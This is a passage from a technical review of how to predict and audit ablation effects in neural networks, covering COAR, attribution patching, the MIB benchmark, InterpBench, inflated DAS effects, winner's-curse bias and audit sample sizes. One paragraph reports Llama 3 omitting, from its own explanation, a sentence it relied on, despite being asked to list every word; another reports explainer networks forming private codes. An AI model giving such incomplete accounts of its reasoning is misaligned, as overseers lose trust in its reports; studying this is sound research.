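Shah and colleagues fitted COAR to their CIFAR-10 classifier with 10% of the filters ablated, then tested the same coefficients on larger ablations. The average correlation fell from 0.74 at 10% to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. They also fitted COAR to GPT-2 and Phi-2 with 2.5% of components ablated. At 5%, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.83 for GPT-2 and from 0.66 to 0.58 for Phi-2. At 1%, it rose to 0.89 for GPT-2 and stayed at 0.66 for Phi-2.

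The correlations decline gradually over fairly small changes in the fraction. They also do not show whether COAR predicts the right average margin at the new fraction, because adding the same amount to every prediction would not change them.

In the running example, the predictor fitted at an ablation fraction of 0.1 has a correlation of 0.63 with the outputs at a fraction of 0.5. Its R² there is only 0.22, and its average prediction is 6.46, compared with a real average of 5.5. Correcting the slope and intercept with a few measured ablations could raise R² to 0.39. The best linear predictor for that fraction reaches 0.71, so most of the shortfall in R² comes from the wrong relative weights on A, B and C.

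### New inputs and new datasets

Shah and colleagues also tested COAR on six corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. The average correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the ablation fraction. They fitted new coefficients for every corrupted image, so the result shows that a linear predictor also works on unfamiliar images, but not that coefficients fitted on one image predict ablation effects on another.

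Their edits give indirect evidence that some coefficients also apply to altered images. Removing eight filters made a classifier stop recognizing chain-link fences, and it had the same effect on sketches and other altered images without changing average accuracy on them.

Bair and colleagues tested whether heads found with one dataset matter on another that uses the same skill. Removing the five heads they found with GSM8K's word problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a separate arithmetic dataset by 60.2 points, about 90% of the 67.2-point drop from removing heads chosen on the arithmetic dataset itself. Removing the arithmetic heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points, compared with 40.6 for heads chosen on GSM8K.

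Yet the same method had low recall. Bair and colleagues compared the five heads it picked for GSM8K with the five whose individual ablation did the most damage in an exhaustive search. Average recall was 0.33 with 100 evaluations, 0.40 with 200 and 0.53 with 300, so the method found between about 1.7 and 2.7 of the five heads on average.

Both results can be true because the heads differ widely in importance. Removing just two, L16H21 and L15H13, lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. Suppose that removing each of the true top five heads lowered accuracy by 20, 15, 2, 2 and 1 points respectively, and that these effects were additive. A method that found only the first two would have a recall of 0.40 but would account for 35 of the 40 points.

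The exhaustive ranking is also an unreliable standard below the first few heads. It uses 100 questions, so a single answer can change a head's score by a point and alter the order. When the method used 300 evaluations, ablating the five heads it chose did slightly more damage on average than ablating the exhaustive search's five, although the two lists shared only about half their heads.

The low recall is still a problem for anyone who wants to interpret each head on the list. With 100 evaluations, average recall was only 0.5 even for the top two heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar problem with circuits, citing evidence that moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict how well they reproduce a model's behaviour.

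### New prompts and new tasks

Li and Subramani measured consistency (how far a task uses the same components from prompt to prompt) and specificity (how much more those components matter to their own task than to others). The table adds a second scoring method to the results given earlier. It shows the median share of a prompt's top components that also rank in the top 10% for at least half of the task's prompts. The last column shows how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own recurring components instead of another task's.

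| Components | Scoring method | Share covered | Extra loss on own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The contrast between large and small components appears with both scoring methods, although the methods often identify different components as important. The overlap shrinks when components must rank in the top 10% for every prompt. Under EAP-IG, the heads and blocks that met this requirement covered only 38.5% of a prompt's list on average.

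A component can be shared across most prompts without being important. On Boolean logic problems, ablating the shared heads and blocks did little more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and type. On the name task, ablating the shared neurons did not change accuracy.

Li and Subramani also tested the heads and blocks that were in one task's set but not in another's. Removing these usually hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was an exception. When its components were removed, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

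A predictor could therefore appear to generalize to a new task just by learning which MLP blocks the model needs for every task. To rule this out, the test should compare the predictor with a baseline that assigns each component its average effect over the training tasks. Only an improvement over this baseline would show that the predictor has learned something about the new task.

Learned predictors may also fail to carry over to new prompts for the same task. For example, GUIDED-AP's learned corrections helped on new factual prompts but increased the error on the name task in one model.

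### New training seeds

Two models with the same architecture, trained from different random initial weights (seeds), can behave almost identically but distribute computation differently across their components. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether ablation effects carry over between such models, using 104,448-parameter transformers that track matching brackets.

McCann measured the effects of ablating ten components in one network and used them as predictions for four others. A search first aligned the networks' heads, neurons and internal coordinates as closely as possible. Predicted and measured effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, although three of the four networks matched the first one's outputs within a strict preset limit. The conditions were also favourable, since all five networks shared the same fixed input and output weights. With only ten components,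 however, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 0.52 runs from about −0.16 to 0.87.

Within a single network, integrated gradients predicted the ablation effects with a correlation above 0.999, but this is true by definition. The method integrates gradients along each component's own path, here from its mean activation to its normal one, which always gives the exact effect of mean ablation if the steps are small enough.

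For example, suppose the output is the square of an activation that is normally 3 and has a mean of 1. Replacing the activation with its mean lowers the output from 9 to 1, a fall of 8. The slope averages 4 between these points, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 also gives 8. McCann points out that comparing the two results checks only that the calculation used enough steps.

McCann repeated the single-network test on Pythia-70m, a language model, ablating each of its six layers. The correlation was 0.98 for integrated gradients, which comes from the same identity, and 0.05 for attribution patching. The low correlation is a real failure, but it is based on only six ablations, and the test used loss as the output. That is a hard case for attribution patching because the gradient of the loss is usually small after training.

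McCann also compared activations and the effects of steering vectors (directions added to activations to change behaviour) across nine Pythia-70m seeds, but did not compare ablations. An auxiliary network trained to reconstruct one seed's activations did worse on another seed's than a constant would, until McCann rotated the second seed's activations to line up with the first's. A predictor that reads activations, such as a causal importance function or an explainer model, might need a similar rotation to work on a new seed.

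Importance scores attached to fixed positions in the network may not carry over between training seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared seeds of Pythia-14M and found that heads that attend to the previous token appear at similar times in training but at different positions. A score for the third head in layer 2 may therefore be applied to a head with a different role in another seed. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads by their attention patterns instead. This could be used to match heads across seeds before testing predicted effects, as long as the matching does not use the ablation results being predicted.

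### Benchmarks with a shared scoring rule

Methods are hard to compare when each paper uses its own tasks and scores. *MIB* gives all methods the same tasks, models and prompt pairs, and scores them on private test prompts. For the name task, these prompts include names and objects that are not in the public data.

A method ranks the connections (edges) between components, and the benchmark keeps only the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them. It patches the rest with activations from another prompt and computes

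share recovered = [y(kept) − y(none)] / [y(all) − y(none)],

where y is the logit difference with the stated edges kept. Plotting this share against the fraction of edges kept gives a curve, which the benchmark scores in two ways:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **Circuit–model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better.

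If the kept edges recovered 120% at every size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2. Leaving out components that oppose the right answer raises CPR, but CMD is best when the kept edges match the full model.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods for ranking or selecting components. The table combines some of these entries with the original results. The first three numeric columns give CMD. The last gives the probability that a real edge ranks above a false one in a model with a known circuit, so 1 is best and guessing should score 0.5.

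| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
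| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | not reported |
| Selecting stable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | not reported |

The learned mask has one number for each edge, and gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the output while keeping few edges. The mask does as well as the gradient methods on the names task but worse on multiple choice, and it needs too much memory for the larger models.

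Exact patching does well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen and on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that the researchers had to use fewer prompts, and the exact effects of patching single edges may not predict the effect of patching many together.

The competition's best CPR results came from averaging the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask. On the name task in GPT-2, this average had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Another team recalculated edge scores on resampled prompts and removed edges whose scores kept changing sign. This method had some of the best CMD results, but on multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

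Results on GPT-2 can poorly predict results on other models, even on the same task. On the name task, a method that scores whole paths through the network had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen.

Changing the replacement value between scoring and testing can also affect results on the benchmark, whose tests always patch from another prompt. On GPT-2's name task, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when its scores also used patches from another prompt, and 0.29 when they used the mean. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was much smaller, with CMDs of 0.18 and 0.20 respectively.

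Neither comparison includes a regression on random ablations, such as COAR, the Lasso or ProxySPEX, so these results do not show how learned predictors of ablation effects compare with gradients. The scoring also uses only the order of the edges or the choice of which to keep, so halving every estimated effect would not change a method's score.

### Models with known circuits

Shared scoring still does not show which components a network really uses. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues deal with this by training 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They assign each step of a known algorithm to a component, then train the network on three requirements:

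- It must give the right answers when nothing is patched.
- Patching an assigned component from another input must change the output as the algorithm predicts.
- Patching any other component must leave the output unchanged.

Without the last requirement, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output in some networks.

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. EAP-IG and ACDC, a search that tests connections with real patches, did best, while plain edge attribution patching did poorly. But in the one model in *MIB* with a known circuit, the plain version scored slightly higher (0.73) than EAP-IG with blended inputs (0.71), so rankings from one planted circuit may not hold for others.

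These networks are more realistic than transformers compiled directly from programs, whose weights are mostly zero, but they are small and each performs only one task. Their training also discourages backup components, because if one component compensated for a patched one, the output would not change in the way the algorithm predicts. Good results on these networks are therefore weak evidence that a predictor will work on networks with self-repair.

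Newer evidence suggests that the usual scores may not identify the right circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four methods on fourteen tasks, producing 1,680 circuits, and measured their behaviour on separate prompts. Even when two circuits had the same size and came from the same method, the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on those prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for such comparisons, reports recovered behaviour, overlap, ablation results and usefulness in applications separately because they need not agree.

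### Changes still to test

The most useful missing test of COAR would fit coefficients on some images and use them, without refitting, to predict the effects of joint ablations on other images. The method's value at scale depends on whether these predictions are accurate.

Evidence on changed models is also limited. McCann's seed test covers only single ablations in tiny networks, and none of the studies above tests whether a predictor fitted to a language model still works after the model is fine-tuned or trained with another seed. Explainer models, which matched the exact result of a patch at most 64% of the time, have been tested only on patches from one dataset of facts.

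There is also a gap in testing joint ablations under changed conditions. Bair and colleagues showed that the same five heads matter on two mathematics datasets, but they did not test whether the predicted effects of ablating other combinations of heads carry over. A predictor could rank the main heads correctly on both datasets and still miss a backup head that matters on only one.

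## How far a predictor can be trusted without repeating the ablations

A causal importance function or an explainer model is itself a network that nobody fully understands, so it needs checking too. Explaining it with a third network would only repeat the problem, but anyone can check its predictions by comparing them with measured ablation effects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly treats explanations in general as simpler models that stand in for a network on a chosen set of questions. A predictor is meant to avoid most ablation measurements, though, so how far it can be trusted depends on which errors a limited number of checks can miss.

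### Answers hidden in the choice of features

A predictor can score well by taking a shortcut. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied explainers for input features in which a selector network picks the parts of an input that matter and a second network predicts the label from those parts alone. Training adjusts both networks together to make the predictions accurate.

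One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, although one pixel can't show which digit an image contains. The selector had learned to recognise the digit and encode it in the pixel's position, which takes only ten positions for ten digits.

Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, replaces the second network with an independent one. They train it on inputs with each feature hidden at random half the time, so it cannot learn the selector's code, and then give it the selected features. L2X's accuracy fell to 11.4%, barely better than guessing. Their own method, REAL-X, which trains its second network on random masks from the start, scored 86.7%. Retraining the evaluator on the explainer's selections would not work as a test, because the evaluator could learn the code too, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) also points out.

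EVAL-X can still fail to detect encoded answers. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) explained film-review classifications by picking the ten words in each review most typical of the predicted label (*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*). This method uses no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored 83.7% on EVAL-X, close to the classifier's own 92.5%.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as encoding the label if the choice of features carries information about the label beyond what the values of those features carry. For example, an explainer might select a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise, so that the choice of feature indicates pneumonia even though neither feature does.

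*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* proves that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot encode. But if the explainer may select only a few features, an encoding explanation can outscore one that doesn't encode. The paper's stricter test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for information about the label that the choice of features carries beyond their values. It detected encoding in REAL-X's explanations and in Llama 3's explanations of how it read short film reviews. The last sentence of each review determined which of two adjectives described the film. In over 70% of cases, Llama selected the right adjective but left out that sentence, although the prompt asked for every word it had relied on.

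A causal importance function takes the input, so it could in principle compute the next token itself and mark as important only a component that produces that token. VPD's random and worst-case ablations make this harder. A regression on random masks avoids the problem because the experimenter draws the masks without regard to the input. Testing on real ablations, with masks the predictor did not generate, guards against this for any predictor.

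Text explanations have a similar weakness. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audited a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of activations. Activations reconstructed from these descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). But when Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false ones, one at a time, the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive.

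On artificial data with known content, the describing and reconstructing networks developed private codes in all five standard runs, and the reconstruction depended on false wording. With an independently trained reconstructor, the reconstruction mostly stopped depending on false wording but still depended on true claims.

### Effects enlarged by training

A predictor can also accurately predict effects that the experiment itself has inflated. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in a model's activations and patches only the part of the activation along it. In six small language models, patching this part changed the output more than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Such inflation can mislead researchers, who often take a larger effect as better evidence that they have found where the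 model represents something.

Patching part of an activation can change the output more than patching all of it, if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose switching to another prompt changes an activation by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit added to either number. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching only the part along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) adds (0.854, 0.354), which raises the output by 1.207. The extra comes from the second number, which switching prompts doesn't change. Training that rewards a larger effect favours such directions.

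At the last activation before the output, patching everything has exactly the same effect as switching the whole prompt. DAS with its usual objective had a median effect between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the objective was responsible by changing only the objective. When they trained DAS to match the real effect, it came within 3% of that effect at the median.

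Testing on new prompts did not reveal the problem. On held-out prompts from one factual benchmark, the usual version of DAS exceeded the real effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could do so. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a comparison at every site:

1. Patch the whole activation there, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and take the larger contribution as the reference.
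2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference shows no effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

Another recommended check is to repeat the learned patch with all later attention weights held fixed. Across all sites, this removed 58% of the excess, which suggests that much of the excess came from changing where later heads attend. The reference is not a strict upper limit on natural effects, because patching only some positions can itself move the output further than switching the whole prompt.

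A predictor trained on DAS effects would also learn their inflation, and could then match new DAS measurements perfectly. Plain ablations and whole-activation patches make better training data. Optimal ablation also learns the value it inserts, but it does so by minimizing the damage, so it can't inflate effects in this way.

### Overestimates at the top of a ranking

Even if every estimate is right on average, the lowest estimates tend to be too low and the largest too high, because selecting extreme estimates also selects for errors in the same direction. Pruning the components with the lowest predictions therefore does more damage than predicted. Suppose 1,000 components have no effect, and their estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate will average about 3.2 and the top ten about 2.6, so someone who looked only at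 the top ten would see apparently strong effects.

The component with the largest estimated effect tends to have a smaller real effect than estimated, which is called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this overestimate when real effects vary between components. On average, the top component's real lead over the mean equals its estimated lead multiplied by the share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences. If the noise and the real effects each have a standard deviation of 1, that share is half. The largest of 1,000 estimates then averages about 4.6, but that component's real effect averages only 2.3.

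Ranking components on held-out data still favours those whose scores are too high by chance, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains for model leaderboards. Choosing the components with one set of data and measuring their effects again with another corrects for this. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), for example, selects heads on one set of examples, then ablates them on new ones alongside matched control heads.

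*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a further control, which is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. If the top components there look just as important, the ranking is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned. The title refers to a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests. Likewise, testing 1,000 useless components at the 5% level will flag about 50 by chance.

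The problem gets worse when the predictor is used to search for the best combination. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that a model can have a very low average error while the prediction that looks best is badly wrong, because the search finds the rare cases where the model errs. In the running example, the linear predictor fitted at an ablation fraction of 0.1 predicts that removing A and B has an effect of 1.2, the smallest of any pair. The actual effect is 6, and only one training mask in 100 removes both.

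Checking only the top-ranked components will miss important ones that the predictor ranked too low. For example, Zhang and Wang found a GPT-2 head that ranked 27th by gradient estimate but 7th by true effect, so checking only the top 20 would have missed it. Some checks should therefore cover components chosen at random from the rest of the list.

### Rare errors

A predictor with a low average error can still make a few serious mistakes. To look for them, a researcher can decide in advance what counts as a serious mistake, such as a prediction that is off by more than half a logit, and then run n randomly chosen ablations. If a share q of all predictions are serious mistakes, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)^n. If the test finds none, setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on q, which is about 3/n.

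| Random checks, all without error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One error in 59 checks raises the upper limit on the predictor's error rate from 5% to about 8%. If the researcher then improves the predictor, the new version needs a new set of checks, because the old ones were used to improve it.

An error rate below 1% could still mean as many as 227 errors among the 22,720 filters in Shah and colleagues' larger classifier, and as many as about 2.6 million among the 258 million pairs of filters.

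The limit applies only to the population that the checks came from. It does not cover other prompts if all fifty-nine ablations were run on one prompt, or the joint effect of ablating several components if each check ablated only one.

Random checks also don't cover deliberately chosen cases. If one mask in a million causes a failure, 299 random checks will almost certainly miss it, but a search for damaging masks may find it quickly. A search that finds nothing still doesn't prove that no damaging mask exists.

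### Readable and opaque predictors

The predictors in use differ in how much a person can learn by inspecting them.

| Predictor | What a person can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | One average effect per component | Interactions |
| Decision trees | The largest interactions, once extracted | Interactions too rare in the training masks |
| Small network | Its inputs and outputs | Why it gives a particular prediction |
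| Language model | An answer in words | Whether the answer depends on the activation or only on the prompt |

A user who can read a predictor's formula can spot a mistake before running another ablation. A linear formula has no term for A and B together, so the user knows to test pairs. But a readable coefficient can still be wrong, as when A and B each get 0 because no training mask ablates both. A formula with 22,720 coefficients for every image is also too long to read usefully.

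The argument for accepting an opaque predictor is that it only needs to predict well, which audits can measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly values explanations for the prediction and control they allow. If a network predicts joint effects better than a linear formula on fresh random masks, rejecting it for being opaque means accepting larger errors.

An audit of a predictor covers only the conditions sampled. When the inputs change or further training alters the model, an opaque predictor gives little indication of which predictions have become unreliable. It is also less useful for understanding the network, since it can predict that a head matters without giving a reason. Explainer models give answers in words, but Li and colleagues advise checking these answers when the stakes are high.

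An opaque predictor is easier to justify when it is used to screen many components in a fixed model, because real ablations will catch its false alarms. If two predictors do equally well in the audit, the readable one is the better choice because it gives more clues about where it might fail.

### When to run the real ablation

A predictor is good enough to rank candidates if it does better than simple baselines on new ablations and the researcher will ablate the top candidates to measure their effects. The researcher can also ablate a random sample of the rejected candidates to estimate how many important components the ranking misses.

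A researcher can use predictions to support a claim about a large group of components if they also ablate a random sample from that group. Suppose a predictor gives 20,000 neurons an average effect of 0.30, and ablating 300 random neurons shows that its predictions are too high by 0.05 on average. The corrected average is 0.25, with a 95% margin of about 0.02 either way if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The evidence for the claim then comes from the measured sample, and the predictor makes the estimate more precise. The researcher should choose the inputs and masks for the ablations independently of the predictor, and should not extend the claim beyond the conditions sampled.

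Claims about a particular head or circuit need the real ablation, because a low error rate across thousands of components doesn't show that any particular prediction is right. Decisions to delete components or release an edited model also need the real ablation. By then there is usually only one mask left to test, and testing it takes little compute compared with the search that produced it. If a single failure would be serious, the final model also needs a search for inputs on which it fails.
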